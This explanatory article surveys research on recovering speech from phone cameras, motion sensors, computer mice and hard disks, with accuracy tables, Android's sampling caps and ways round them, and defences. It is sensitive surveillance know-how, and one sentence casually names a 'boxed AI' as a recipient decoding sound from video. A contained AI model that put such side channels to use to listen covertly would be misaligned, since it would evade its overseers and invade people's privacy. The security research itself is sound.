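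To extract the sound, their software compares each frame with the first and estimates how far every pixel has moved in each direction. It then averages these movements across groups of columns, which produces eight signals for 1080p video, each with one value per row. The Google Pixel 2 read 34,000 rows a second. At 30 frames a second, with 1,080 rows in each frame, it was reading rows about 95% of the time. The iPhone 12 Pro read 160,000 rows a second and finished each frame sooner, so it was reading rows only about 40% of the time, even at 60 frames a second.

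These sampling rates are far higher than the frequencies recovered. With a test tone that rose from 50 to 650 Hz, the Pixel 2 recovered frequencies up to about 600 Hz. Long and colleagues attribute this limit mostly to the mechanical path through the loudspeaker, table and phone. Speech without frequencies above 600 Hz keeps the pitch of the voice but loses most of what distinguishes words. People found the recovered words hard to recognise, and the speech-to-text engines of Google, IBM and Apple detected no speech.

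### What Side Eye could recognise

Long and colleagues therefore trained a classifier. They started from HuBERT Large, a neural network already trained on about 60,000 hours of ordinary speech, and adapted it to the camera's signals. They tested it on 10,000 recordings of single digits spoken by ten men and ten women. The classifier had to choose among ten digits, twenty speakers or two genders.

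With a Pixel 3 beside a loudspeaker playing at 85 dB, it correctly identified the spoken digit 80.7% of the time, the speaker 91.3% of the time and the speaker's gender 99.7% of the time. Across ten phones from Google, Samsung and Apple, accuracy ranged from 57% to 81% for digits and from 77% to 91% for speakers, and was above 99% for gender on every phone. The next table gives results in other situations, all from a Pixel 2 except the one for a phone's own loudspeaker, for which Long and colleagues used a Samsung S20+.

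| Situation | Digits (%) | Speakers (%) | Gender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Beside the loudspeaker, 85 dB | 79.7 | 91.0 | 99.9 |
| Same, 65 dB (normal conversation) | 68.2 | 76.1 | 98.8 |
| Same, 55 dB (quiet conversation) | 27.7 | 34.8 | 80.3 |
| Same, 45 dB (whisper) | 13.3 | 8.9 | 54.5 |
| Three metres along a conference table, 65 dB | 31.0 | 41.9 | 83.2 |
| In a mannequin's shirt pocket, loudspeaker on the floor, 85 dB | 45.7 | 66.4 | 95.9 |
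| On a different desk, 85 dB | 14.3 | 19.6 | 75.7 |
| In a different room, 85 dB | 15.2 | 15.2 | 66.9 |
| The phone's own loudspeaker, about 60 dB | 32.4 | 53.9 | 89.0 |

The structure between loudspeaker and phone can matter more than the distance. On a wooden desk, accuracy on digits rose from 58% at 10 centimetres to 70% at 130 centimetres. Long and colleagues think a metal brace under the desk stiffened it near the loudspeaker and left the far edge freer to vibrate. The camera's view also had some effect. Accuracy on digits was 80% with a light, patterned carpet in view, 70% with a darker carpet and 68% with a ceiling.

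The 15.2% accuracy on digits from another room is above chance, but it calls for caution because the classifier also scored 16% at 35 dB, where Long and colleagues describe its accuracy as in the range of guessing. The results for speakers and gender are better evidence that some sound reached the camera.

These are all closed-set tasks, which are much easier than transcription. Each recording held one word from a list of ten. Even so, if errors were independent, a classifier that is right 80.7% of the time would get a four-digit code right about 42% of the time, and a sixteen-digit card number about 3% of the time. Long and colleagues also split the recordings at random into training and test sets. With only twenty speakers, this meant the classifier had trained on other recordings of every voice in the test set. To identify a speaker, an eavesdropper would need samples of that person's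 speech in advance.

The classifier's accuracy also depended on the phone. When Long and colleagues trained it on a Pixel 5 and tested it on a Samsung S20+, it got 25% of digits right. Training on an iPhone 12 Pro instead gave 20%. Training on both together gave a surprisingly high 63%, slightly better than training on the Samsung itself. This suggests that an eavesdropper with a varied collection of phones might not need the victim's model of phone, but the evidence is limited to one combination of three phones.

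Live speech produced no discernible signal, whether the person talking was holding the phone or sitting in front of it at a table. Airborne sound carries too little energy to shake the lens enough, and soft tissue transmits vibration poorly. The leak is therefore limited to sound from loudspeakers, such as the other person's voice on a call, a voice message or a television. According to the *Side Eye* project page, future cameras with higher resolution and less noise might be able to capture live speech.

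### Compression, stabilisation and shared video

Long and colleagues recorded their videos with their own app, using settings that favoured the method. The app set the exposure to one millisecond, switched off autofocus and stabilisation, and kept compression to a minimum. On Android it stored each frame as a complete picture at one bit per pixel, or about 62 million bits a second for 1080p video at 30 frames a second. A streaming service might send video of the same size at around 5 million bits a second.

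Video codecs save space by storing most frames as changes from other frames. The encoder describes a block of the picture as a copy of a block in another frame, moved by some distance, and adds a correction. Common codecs express the distance in quarter-pixel steps and round the corrections, coarsely when the bit rate is low. This rounding is likely to erase a movement of a hundredth of a pixel. The larger shifts from a loose lens are more likely to survive, though the encoder may still smooth away the small differences between rows that carry the higher frequencies.

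Image stabilisation is meant to cancel hand tremor, which lies below 20 Hz, but Long and colleagues found that it also added distortions that did not come from the sound. This happened with both optical stabilisation, which moves the lens, and electronic stabilisation, which shifts the picture in software. Autofocus also added distortions, because the vibration changed the focus and triggered corrections. Long exposures weaken the signal further by averaging the vibration over time. A 600 Hz tone completes exactly six cycles in a 10-millisecond exposure, so it averages out to zero. Cameras on automatic settings tend to use long exposures in dim rooms.

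Changing a video's frame rate removes samples or mixes them. Converting the 2014 video from 60 to 30 frames a second by dropping every other frame would increase the share of missing samples from 30% to 65%. Each gap would last about 22 milliseconds, which is more than four cycles of a 200 Hz vowel. Conversion can also blend neighbouring frames, which averages positions recorded a sixtieth of a second apart. Tones at 30, 90, 150 Hz and so on, in steps of 60 Hz, then cancel because they are half a cycle out of step between the two frames.

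Reducing the resolution from 1080 by 1920 pixels to 480 by 640 cut the amplitude of the signal by about 60%. Turning the volume down by 10 dB cut it by more, about 75%, yet accuracy on digits fell only from 79.7% to 77.0%. Long and colleagues infer from this that lower resolution would give people little protection. They did not run the classifier on low-resolution video, though, and footage that someone has shrunk has usually been compressed as well.

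None of these experiments used archived or streamed video, and nobody seems to have published a case of recovering speech from such footage. The nearest test is a rising tone that Long and colleagues recorded with a phone's standard camera app, without optimising any settings. They present the result as what an eavesdropper without their knowledge of cameras could recover, but they give no recognition scores for speech recorded this way. On the project page, they warn people to be careful about sharing muted videos filmed near a loudspeaker. The physics supports the warning, but the published accuracies do not apply to clips sent through a messaging service.

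Anyone who receives a finished file, including a boxed AI, also has to estimate the delay between rows. A 10% error changes every frequency measured within a frame by about 10%. Davis and colleagues found the delay for their camera by measuring the slope of a line in the picture, and Long and colleagues adjusted theirs until a recorded 200 Hz tone came out at 200 Hz. A recipient who knows the phone model could look up or measure the delay in advance.

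### Defences in the camera

Long and colleagues compared several defences, using the Pixel 2 at 85 dB as the baseline. They tested the rubber mat physically and simulated the shutter changes by altering signals they had already recorded. They again used a magnet to imitate a camera with a locked lens.

| Defence | Digits (%) | Speakers (%) | Gender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 91.0 | 99.9 |
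| Rubber mat under the phone | 65.4 | 80.1 | 98.6 |
| Rows read in random order | 60.2 | 76.6 | 98.2 |
| Rows read 19 times faster | 48.9 | 62.9 | 93.3 |
| Locked lens | 16.7 | 16.7 | 65.2 |
| Locked lens and rows in random order | 13.9 | 8.5 | 54.4 |

Reading the rows faster makes a rolling shutter more like a global one, and newer phones are already moving towards faster readout. Each frame then captures less of the sound, but the privacy benefit levels off. In a simulation with readout so fast that each frame captured almost a single instant, the classifier still recognised 39% of the digits and 42% of the speakers. It had little more than one measurement per frame, or 30 a second. The voice's frequencies would survive only as aliases below 15 Hz, although the size of the movement would still follow the loudness and length of each word. That may be enough to tell some digits apart, but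 would be of little use for recovering open conversation.

Holding the lens still was the most effective single change, because it removes most of the movement before the sensor samples the image. Long and colleagues propose stiffer springs or small pillars that grip the lens whenever autofocus and stabilisation are off. Stiffer springs would need a stronger motor, which would make the camera larger or more expensive, or increase its power use. Users can already hold the lens with an external magnet, but according to the project page this may damage the camera. The page reports no effective software fix. The simplest precaution is to keep the phone off any surface that a loudspeaker is shaking.

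Locking the lens would protect only the picture, not the gyroscope readings that many Android phones attach to the frames for stabilisation. *Your Camera Can Hear You* found that on some models these readings continue after the user has switched off camera access and the frames have gone blank.

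## Speech from a phone's motion sensors

Phones use their accelerometer and gyroscope to turn the screen, count steps and steady the camera. An Android app needs the user's permission to record from the microphone, but it can read these two sensors without asking. If their readings contain speech, almost any app could eavesdrop. Researchers disagreed for several years about whether the readings contain speech, and the path the sound takes to the sensor explains most of the disagreement.

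### How sound reaches the sensors

The mass in an accelerometer shifts in proportion to the acceleration at frequencies below its own resonance. A surface that vibrates f times a second, moving a distance x either way, has a peak acceleration of (2πf)²x. If a tabletop moves a tenth of a micrometre either way at 150 Hz, a phone moving with it accelerates by up to 0.09 metres per second squared (m/s²). The same movement at 300 Hz would produce four times the acceleration, which partly makes up for the weaker response of most objects at high frequencies.

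A phone's gyroscope has no spinning wheel. Instead, the chip keeps a tiny mass vibrating more than 20,000 times a second. When the phone turns, the Coriolis force pushes the mass sideways:

F = 2m v × ω,

where m is the mass, v its velocity and ω the rate of rotation. The force acts at right angles to both the movement and the axis of rotation, and the chip measures the resulting sideways vibration as a change in capacitance. Anything else that pushes the mass in that direction looks like rotation. According to Michalevsky and colleagues, sound can do this by shaking the chip's package or by passing through the package to the mass itself. The effect is strongest near the frequency at which the chip drives the mass. Makers set that frequency above the range of hearing, where there is little sound, so speech has only a weak effect.

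Speech can reach these sensors through the air, through a table that the phone shares with a loudspeaker, or through the phone's frame from its own loudspeaker a few centimetres away. The two solid paths carry far more vibration, because air is so much less dense than a phone that most airborne sound bounces off it.

### A loudspeaker on the same table

In the 2014 *Gyrophone* experiments, Michalevsky and colleagues played sounds through a loudspeaker system with a subwoofer and read a phone's gyroscope 200 times a second. An 80 Hz tone visibly raised the readings at 75 dB and left a peak in their frequency spectrum at 57 dB, which is quieter than normal conversation. Tones above the 100 Hz Nyquist limit had to be louder to be detected, at least 67 dB for 150 Hz and 77 dB for 250 Hz. These higher tones appeared in the data as aliases at lower frequencies, so a 280 Hz tone appeared at 80 Hz.

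The speech test used recordings of five men and five women, each saying the ten digits and "oh" twice, at about 75 dB. Nobody could have understood the gyroscope's signal by listening to it. A general-purpose speech recogniser trained on the signal identified 14% of the words, compared with 9% for guessing. The same recogniser had identified about 40% of the words in the original audio reduced to 200 samples a second. The low sampling rate therefore accounts for only part of the failure, and the rest probably came from noise and distortion by the table and sensor.

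Michalevsky and colleagues got better results with dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes one recording in time until it best matches another. They gave each new word the label of the known recordings it matched most closely.

| Task | Guessing (%) | Nexus 4 (%) | Galaxy S III (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 50 | 84 | 58 |
| Which of ten speakers | 10 | 50 | 17 |
| Which of 11 words, ten speakers | 9 | 17 | 7 |
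| Which of 11 words, one known speaker | 9 | 65 | Not reported |

The 65% comes from 44 recordings of one person, so the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. On the Galaxy, word recognition was no better than guessing, although a different classifier identified gender 82% of the time. The experiments are good evidence that gyroscope readings can reveal something about who is speaking, but much weaker evidence that they can reveal the words.

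A second phone can add information because it takes its readings at slightly different moments. Combining two streams of 200 readings a second gives up to 400 a second. The phones' clocks aren't synchronised closely enough to measure the offset between the streams, so an eavesdropper has to estimate it from the signals. With two phones, Michalevsky and colleagues recognised 77% of one known speaker's words.

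### Little effect through the air

Michalevsky and colleagues (2014) wrote of eavesdropping on speech "in the vicinity of the phone", which suggests that sound reached the gyroscope through the air. Anand and Saxena (2018) tested whether it had in *Speechless*. They learned from Michalevsky that the loudspeaker had stood on the same surface as the phone, and that the 2014 team hadn't tested live speech. They then tested sound travelling through the air and through a shared surface separately, using a Nexus 5, again at 200 readings a second.

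| Source of speech | Path | Accelerometer | Gyroscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker with subwoofer, 99 dB | Shared table | Strong effect | No visible effect |
| Same loudspeaker, 99 dB | Air | No visible effect | No visible effect |
| Laptop loudspeaker | Shared table | Faint effect | No visible effect |
| Another phone's loudspeaker | Air | No visible effect | No visible effect |
| People talking normally or as loudly as they could | Air | No visible effect | No visible effect |

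In a quiet room, the accelerometer's readings varied by about 0.11 m/s² on each axis. When the loudspeaker was on the same table as the phone and played speech, they varied by up to 7.1 m/s² on the axis perpendicular to the screen. They varied no more than in silence when the loudspeaker stood on a different surface.

A rough calculation shows why the air path is so weak. Conversation at 60 dB has a sound pressure of about 0.02 pascals. On the face of a phone measuring 7 by 15 centimetres, that is a force of 0.0002 newtons, enough to accelerate a 200-gram phone by about 0.001 m/s². The actual acceleration is lower, because low-pitched sound presses on the back of the phone almost as hard as on the front. The readings of the phone at rest varied by roughly a hundred times the calculated acceleration.

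Anand and Saxena found the accelerometer much more sensitive than the gyroscope to vibrations carried through the table. The accelerometer responded to a 280 Hz tone at 72 dB on all four surfaces tested. The gyroscope did not respond on the wooden desks at 92 dB, and on one of the four surfaces it did not respond even at 102 dB. Test tones left similar traces whether the phone was one foot or four feet from the loudspeaker. Anand and Saxena concluded that the threat was real only when a fairly powerful loudspeaker shared a surface with the phone.

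Their method could have missed a weak signal, because they looked for a visible trace in the spectrum or a rise in the range of the readings and did not train a classifier on the data. The 2014 tests had shown that a tone too quiet to raise the readings noticeably can still leave a peak in the spectrum. However, speech is far harder to pull out of noise than a steady tone, because it changes many times a second and leaves little time for averaging. Live speech also produced no discernible signal in the later *Side Eye* experiments with phone cameras. No experiment described here has used a phone's motion sensors to recover the words of someone merely talking nearby.

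### The phone's own loudspeaker

*Speechless* tested whether a phone's motion sensors could pick up speech from another phone's loudspeaker, but not from its own. The following year, Anand, Saxena and three co-authors used a phone's accelerometer to pick up speech from the same phone's loudspeaker in *Motion Sensor-based Privacy Attack on Smartphones* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The Hacker News (2019) reported that the method, called Spearphone, identified the speaker's gender with over 90% accuracy and the speaker with over 80%. Saxena told the site that the user's own voice was still too weak to register.

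Motion sensors pick up whatever the phone plays aloud, including the other person's voice on a speakerphone call, a voice message or an assistant's reply. When someone holds the phone to their ear, the call normally plays through a smaller ear speaker, which shakes the case much less. Some makers have fitted more powerful ear speakers, and in *EarSpy*, Mahdad and colleagues detected vibrations from these too, identifying the gender of the person talking with up to 98.66% accuracy. That test had only two possible answers, so the result is weak evidence about whether the words could be recovered.

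Researchers then moved from short lists of words to continuous speech. *I Spy You* (2023), by Zhang, Liu and Gowda, used motion sensors read 500 times a second and reported a word accuracy of 53.3% to 59.9% with vocabularies of 2,000 to 10,000 words. Word accuracy, as the later papers define it, is

1 − (S + D + I)/N,

where N is the number of words spoken, S the number replaced by wrong ones, D the number left out and I the number added. Extra words count against the score, so it can be lower than the share of words that come out right.

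In one example from *Your Camera Can Hear You*, a program turned "ill be glad to try sir he replied" into "i ll be glad to sty sir she replied". Five of the eight words are correct and a reader could still follow most of the sentence, but three substitutions and one addition bring the score down to 50%.

### Android's cap and a second route to the gyroscope

Since Android 12, apps have received at most 200 motion readings a second by default. To receive more, an app must declare a permission, which can draw scrutiny from Google's app store. Android doesn't ask the user to approve this permission because it classes it as ordinary, according to *From Profiling to Parameterization* (Ji, Wang and Zhang, 2026). Apps with the permission typically receive 400 to 500 readings a second. Android 12 also added a switch that turns off the microphone for all apps. Using it limits the motion sensors to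 200 readings a second, even for apps with the permission.

*Your Camera Can Hear You*, by the same three researchers, found that apps can get around these limits through the camera. Many phones attach gyroscope readings to each frame for stabilisation, often at a high rate, and any app with camera permission can read them. The researchers tested 50 phones from ten makers, released between 2020 and 2026. The camera interface supplied a continuous stream of gyroscope readings on 37 of them, and 26 exceeded the cap.

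| Gyroscope readings per second through the camera | Number of phones |
|---|---|
| No usable stream | 13 |
| About 30 | 8 |
| 90–100 | 3 |
| 400–500 | 20 |
| 800–1,000 | 6 |

The six fastest phones all came out in 2025 or 2026. The rate depended on how the maker had set up each model, and it ranged from 400 to 1,000 Hz among phones with versions of the same processor. These counts don't show what share of phones in use are affected. Vivo and its iQOO brand made 19 of the 50 phones, while Google and Samsung together made six, none of which gave more than about 30 readings a second.

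To check where the data came from, the researchers recorded motion readings from the camera interface and the ordinary interface at the same time on the six fastest phones. Each ordinary reading matched one of the camera's readings to within 100 nanoseconds, and the values were almost identical apart from a constant scale factor. Both interfaces were therefore passing on measurements from the same chip, but the camera interface supplied two to five times as many.

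Four of the six phones had Android's switches for the microphone and camera. Turning off the microphone slowed the ordinary motion readings to about 200 Hz, but neither switch slowed the camera's motion data, which stayed at 800 to 1,000 Hz. Speech is exposed only when an app has the camera open while the phone plays the speech aloud, as during a video call. Anyone who turned off the microphone for privacy during such a call would have had no reason to suspect the camera's motion data.

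### Training without the target phone

A recogniser trained on recordings from one phone tends to do badly on other phone models, as the classifier in *Side Eye* does, because each model has its own resonances and sampling rate. An eavesdropper can seldom borrow the target phone to record hours of speech for training.

Ji and colleagues got round this by simulating the phones. Speech and hardware become mixed only when the sensor makes a recording, so a program can choose each separately and combine them. It takes a sentence from a public collection of audiobooks, which comes with the correct text, and passes it through an imaginary phone with randomly chosen properties. For an accelerometer, the model is roughly

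A(f) ∝ f² × L(f) × C(f) × M(f) × S(f),

where S is the speech at frequency f, and L, C and M are the transfer functions of the loudspeaker, the case and the sensor. The factor f² is there because the loudspeaker's cone produces a displacement and the sensor measures acceleration. C is a sum of several resonances, each with a random frequency, strength and damping. The program then samples the result at a low and slightly irregular rate, so that aliases form as they would in a real phone, and adds noise.

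A neural network learns to turn these simulated signals into text, without training on any real sensor recordings. The simulated phone keeps changing, but each signal is still paired with the correct text, so the network has to rely on features of speech that survive many kinds of distortion.

For the camera study, the researchers adapted this model to the gyroscope and trained the network on about 960 hours of speech. They tested it on the six fastest phones with 816 sentences from 16 people whose voices were not in the training data. Each phone lay on a hard tabletop and played the sentences at full volume. For comparison, they reimplemented the method of *I Spy You*, which starts with a simpler simulation and then trains on real recordings.

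| Method | Real sensor recordings used in training | Mean word accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *I Spy You*, tested on the same phone | 24 hours from that phone | 36.6 |
| *I Spy You*, tested on other phones | 24 hours from one phone | 25.9 |
| *I Spy You*, tested on a sixth phone | 24 hours shared among five phones | 29.7 |
| New simulation | None | 52.1 |
| New simulation, with a language model correcting the text | None | 60.1 |

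Without correction, the new method scored between 45.0% and 61.8% depending on the phone. It beat the older method on every phone, even when the older method had been trained on that phone. The size of this lead is less certain than the lead itself, because the code for *I Spy You* was never released and the rebuilt version scored well below the original's published figures. That gap doesn't prove that the reconstruction was poor, since the published figures came from other phones and a limited vocabulary.

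Some of the gain came from the amount of training speech. With a fifth of the audiobooks, the new method scored 29.6%, only slightly above the older method on unseen phones. The physical detail in the simulation mattered at least as much. When the researchers trained the same network on the full collection but simulated the sensor by keeping only every sixteenth audio sample, it scored 8.2%. Varying the sampling rate alone raised the score to 30.6%, adding the resonances alone raised it to 41.5%, and doing both raised it to 52.1%.

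The average of 52.1% overstates how much of the meaning was recovered. The raw transcripts contained 68.1% of short function words such as "the" and "of", but only 39.9% of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). The language model raised the share of content words to 53.2% by predicting words from context. It also replaced or dropped about 7% of the content words that had been right, and a reader of the corrected text cannot tell which words came from the sensor.

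Lowering the volume cut word accuracy to 34.7% at 80% of maximum and to 19.2% at 60%, mainly because quiet syllables were lost in the noise and whole words disappeared. Holding the phone in the hand at full volume reduced accuracy less, to 45.7%.

### The same approach with accelerometers

Ji and colleagues had introduced the simulation method in July 2026, using accelerometers read through Android's ordinary interface at about 400 to 500 Hz. On six phones that had supplied no training data, word accuracy averaged 38.1%, or 46.3% after a language model corrected the text. The rebuilt *I Spy You* averaged 23.5% on unseen phones. Ji and colleagues' headline claim of a 97% improvement over that figure uses the corrected score. Without the correction, the improvement is 62%.

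The differences between phones were larger than in the camera study. Corrected scores ranged from 24.2% on a Pixel 9 to 67.7% on a Mi 11 Youth, the phones with the lowest and highest sampling rates. But two phones that both sampled at about 460 Hz scored 57.2% and 37.3%. The recording from the lower-scoring phone, a vivo X200, lacked parts of the speech spectrum, and no training could restore them.

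The simulation-trained networks did much better when the words came from a fixed set. They recognised 75.4% of spoken digits on phones absent from the training data, compared with 47.8% for the rebuilt *I Spy You* and 43.1% for a rebuilt version of AccelEve, a 2020 system that trains on recordings from real phones. They picked the right word from a list of 58 keywords 62.2% of the time. A bank's security code read aloud by an automated voice is therefore more exposed than an ordinary conversation on the same phone.

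### What a lower sampling rate removes

The camera study also tested how much a cap on the sampling rate would help. The researchers discarded readings from their recordings to imitate slower sensors, and trained a new network for each rate.

| Readings per second | Mean word accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 800–1,000 | 52.1 |
| 400–499 | 32.4 |
| 160–200 | 2.3 |

A score of 2.3% is practically zero. The test sentences averaged 19 words, so a program that wrote only "the" for every sentence would probably score as high.

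Aliasing explains much of the collapse. A voice with a pitch of 190 Hz also contains overtones at 380 and 570 Hz. When the sensor samples at 998 Hz, the 190 and 380 Hz components keep their frequencies and the 570 Hz component appears at 428 Hz, so all three remain distinct. At 200 Hz, they appear at 10, 20 and 30 Hz. To follow speech, a recogniser has to analyse it in slices of about 25 milliseconds, which are too short to separate frequencies less than about 40 Hz apart. The three components therefore merge, and they overlap with the frequencies of the user's hand movements.

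The 400 to 499 Hz result is more troubling for Android, since apps can reach that rate with the special permission. The accelerometer study's raw result of 38.1%, at similar rates on different phones, supports this finding. A cap of 400 or 500 Hz would therefore leave a useful part of the speech in the data.

Even the 200 Hz cap protects mainly against transcription, because an attacker can still tell a few expected words apart by their changes in loudness. The 2014 experiments, run at 200 Hz, distinguished men from women and, on one phone, identified half the speakers.

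### One sensor behind several interfaces

A cap works only if it covers every way apps can get the readings. Android limited the interface that developers normally use for motion sensors, but the camera software passed on the same measurements under different rules. Switching off the microphone or camera didn't close off the readings either, because neither switch controlled the gyroscope.

Apps could also exceed the cap through the ordinary interface. A motion chip runs at one speed for all the apps that use it, and in both studies a capped app could receive faster readings while another app ran the sensor at a high rate. On five of the six phones in the camera study, a separate app without the special permission received readings at about 200 Hz before the camera was opened and at 400 to 500 Hz afterward. Ji and colleagues reported the fault in the ordinary interface to Google, which acknowledged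 it, and told the affected phone makers about the camera data.

They recommend that Android check the rate at which each app actually receives readings, not just the rate it requests, and that camera software not share its stabilisation data by default. They also advise filtering out high frequencies before reducing the rate, to prevent aliasing. A digital filter can do this if it runs on the original high-rate stream, where those frequencies are still separate from the lower ones.

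Apple's system already blocks apps from reading the camera's gyroscope data and limits ordinary gyroscope readings to 100 a second. Evidence from Android phones suggests that these restrictions prevent apps from transcribing speech, though apps might still be able to recognize a few expected words.

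## Sound from a computer mouse and a hard disk

Researchers have recovered speech from computer mice and hard disks, though both are poor microphones. Sound can slightly move a mouse that nobody is touching, or push a hard disk's head off the middle of its track. Both devices measure position finely enough to register these small position errors, so an eavesdropper who reads the errors is reading a trace of the sound.

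### How a mouse registers sound

An optical mouse contains a tiny camera, typically no more than 30 by 30 pixels, which photographs the lit surface beneath it thousands of times a second. A processor in the mouse finds the shift that best aligns each picture with the previous one and takes that shift as the distance moved. The mouse rounds this distance to a whole number of counts and sends it to the computer. The mouse's resolution, in dots per inch (DPI), sets the size of a count, which is 1.27 micrometres at 20,000 DPI. The polling rate is how often the mouse can send a report, so it acts as the sampling rate.

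Mic-E-Mouse, the method in *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips*, turns these reports into sound. The main results come from a $50 Razer gaming mouse with a resolution of 20,000 DPI and a polling rate of 8,000 Hz. The researchers put a loudspeaker in a sound-insulated box, stretched a thin membrane over a 10-centimetre opening above it, and set the mouse on the membrane. They played recorded speech at 80 dB, measured at the membrane. The membrane moves far more than a desk would, and the researchers describe their results as an upper bound under idealised conditions.

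The paper also calculates that an ordinary wooden desk should work, but the calculation shows very little. It requires one count to be smaller than half the wavelength of the sound in the wood, and that half-wavelength is about 19 centimetres at 8,000 Hz. Even a mouse with a resolution of one dot per inch would meet this requirement. The height of the wave matters much more than its length, and in a desk the height may be a small fraction of a micrometre.

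### Repairing the samples

The reports arrive unevenly because the mouse saves energy by sending nothing until it has moved by at least one count. To put the readings on an even grid of 16,000 a second, the software replaces each one with a ripple and adds the ripples together:

x(t) = Σ xᵢ × sinc((t − tᵢ)/T), summed over all the reports i,

where xᵢ is the movement in report i, tᵢ is its time, T is 1/16,000 of a second, and sinc(u) = sin(πu)/(πu). Each ripple peaks at its own report and dies away on both sides. If the reports were exactly T apart, every ripple would be zero at the time of every other report, and the curve would pass through all the readings. With uneven reports this no longer holds, so the result is an approximation.

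Rounding leaves each report with only 1.83 bits of information, according to the paper. That is equivalent to fewer than four different values, compared with 65,536 in standard digital audio. Even the chip bag in the visual microphone tests moved by less than 0.7 micrometres at 95 dB, which is little more than half a count. Such small movements are probably recoverable only because the readings jitter at high resolution, even when the mouse is still, and this jitter acts as dither.

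The jitter is also noise, and the researchers reduced it with a Wiener filter, which turns each frequency down according to how much of it is likely to be noise. Its gain is

H(f) = S(f)/(S(f) + N(f)),

where S is the expected power of the speech and N that of the noise. Where speech has nine times the power of the noise, the filter keeps 90% of the amplitude. Where the noise has nine times the power of the speech, it keeps 10%. The researchers estimated N from ten-minute recordings of the mouse's jitter, and S from collections of recorded speech. They suggest that an eavesdropper could record the noise late at night, when nobody is using the computer.

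The mouse's frequency response is also uneven and non-linear. Speech appeared faintly, mostly below 500 Hz, while the noise peaked near 1,000 Hz. Plastic and paper surfaces added harmonics, so a 200 Hz tone could leave traces at 400 and 600 Hz. A filter can rebalance the frequencies, but it can't separate harmonics added by the surface from those in the voice. The researchers handled this with a neural network modelled on the smallest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They trained it on paired recordings to reconstruct the original audio from the mouse signal.

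### How much speech the mouse recovered

These steps raised the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 19 dB, from about 0 dB. When 16 volunteers listened to 32 selected samples of spoken digits, they heard no speech in the raw signal or after the Wiener filter. After the network had processed the samples, the volunteers' word error rate was 16.8%. The samples may have been easier than average, because an automatic classifier identified only 61.6% of digits in the wider test. The network had also trained on spoken digits, and a learned model can produce a clear word even when the signal is too faint to determine which word was spoken.

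The next table gives the classifier's accuracy on AudioMNIST, a collection of digits spoken by 60 people. Each row after the baseline changes one condition.

| Condition | Digits (%) | Speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10 | 1.7 |
| Baseline: 80 dB, plastic, 20,000 DPI, 8,000 Hz | 61.6 | 47.7 |
| 70 dB | 53.5 | 32.6 |
| 60 dB | 19.9 | 21.3 |
| 50 dB | 17.8 | 16.1 |
| Paper surface | 55.2 | 36.3 |
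| Cardboard surface | 23.1 | 10.7 |
| 10,000 DPI | 55.3 | 22.7 |
| 4,000 Hz | 38.5 | 21.7 |
| 2,000 Hz | 52.3 | 26.4 |

The figures for speaker recognition are less certain than those for digit recognition. The paper calls this task "speech" in some places and "speaker" in others, and it gives the baseline as 41.65% in one table and 47.65% elsewhere. The 42% in the paper's headline range of 42% to 61% comes from the lower figure. The project page, *Covert Eavesdropping through Computer Mice*, gives 80% for speaker recognition. On VCTK, a collection of longer recordings by 110 English speakers, the classifier scored 62.3%, compared with 75.3% on the original audio.

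Oddly, the mouse also did better at 2,000 Hz than at 4,000 Hz, and the researchers suggest that a limitation in the hardware or the signal processing is the cause. Halving the resolution reduced the score on digits by only six points, while lowering the volume from 80 to 60 dB reduced it by more than forty.

### Mouse movement, desks and mats

The researchers assume that people talk at 60 to 80 dB, but 60 dB is at the upper end of normal conversation, and at that level the classifier identified only one digit in five correctly. A real voice would also have to shake the desk through the air. In the experiments with phone motion sensors, sound travelling through the air had almost no effect, and no test of Mic-E-Mouse used a person talking across an ordinary desk.

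Moving the mouse interferes with the recording. A hand moving at ten centimetres a second produces about ten counts in every report at 8,000 Hz, many times more than the sound does. The researchers say an eavesdropper can use the moments when the mouse is still, as it often is while someone is talking. They suggest that better motion tracking or noise cancellation might help when it is moving. They assume the desk's top is no more than three centimetres thick, and acknowledge that thick or rigid surfaces block the signal. They recommend a mouse mat that absorbs vibration as the simplest defence. An organisation could also ban the most sensitive mice. The researchers notified the makers of 26 affected products.

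Collecting the mouse data is easier than recovering a good signal from it. Ordinary programs can read mouse movements without special privileges, and games and drawing software have good reasons to read them at a high rate. The researchers showed this by modifying OpenBlok, an open-source version of Tetris, to record the movements and send them to a server. A web page is a much weaker threat because browsers normally report movements only as often as the screen refreshes, typically 60 times a second.

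### Using the mouse's camera directly

In *Repurposing Optical Mice for Acoustic Eavesdropping*, Mei (2025) argues that displacement reports are generally too coarse to carry sound, and uses the camera's pixels instead. Many mouse sensors have a register, intended for testing, that gives the brightness of one pixel from each frame. Mei changed the firmware (built-in software) of a Logitech mouse to read this register 3,700 times a second. Sound moves the surface up and down, which changes its distance from the camera and therefore the pixel's brightness.

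The mouse reads a 26-by-26 grid one pixel at a time, so bright and dark spots on the desk create a false pattern that repeats every 676 readings, or 5.47 times a second. A small delay at the start of each row adds another false tone at 142 Hz, which is within the range of a voice. Mei first divides each reading by that pixel's brightness in silence, which removes most of the pattern. The remaining signal is noisy and has only 128 brightness levels, so a neural network then cleans it up.

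The recovered sound had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 7.3 dB with a loudspeaker within 20 centimetres of the mouse. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other about displacement reports, because Mei's loudspeaker shared a surface with the mouse, while the Mic-E-Mouse tests used a membrane that moved much more easily. The pixel method would send about 26,000 bits a second if it sent one seven-bit pixel per frame. *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips* dismisses the method as easy to discover because it would send 17.5 million bits a second, but that figure assumes it sends whole pictures.

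### The hard disk's feedback loop

A hard disk stores data in circular tracks on spinning platters, and a head at the end of a moving arm reads them. The tracks are only 200 to 250 nanometres wide, so the drive has to correct the head's position continually. Each track has magnetic patterns called servo sectors at fixed points around it. As each sector passes under the head, the drive uses its signal to calculate how far the head is from the centre of the track, a measurement called the position error signal. The drive then adjusts the current in the motor that moves the arm, pushing the head back towards the centre. A disk that turns 7,200 times a minute and has, say, 200 servo sectors on each track would take 24,000 readings a second, more than enough for speech.

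In *Hard Drive of Hearing*, Kwong, Xu and Fu (2019) used the error signal from the loop that positions a hard disk's head as a microphone. Sound pushes the head off course, and the loop needs time to respond, so part of the movement remains in the error signal. Such loops generally cancel slow disturbances better than fast ones, which would weaken the lowest sounds most.

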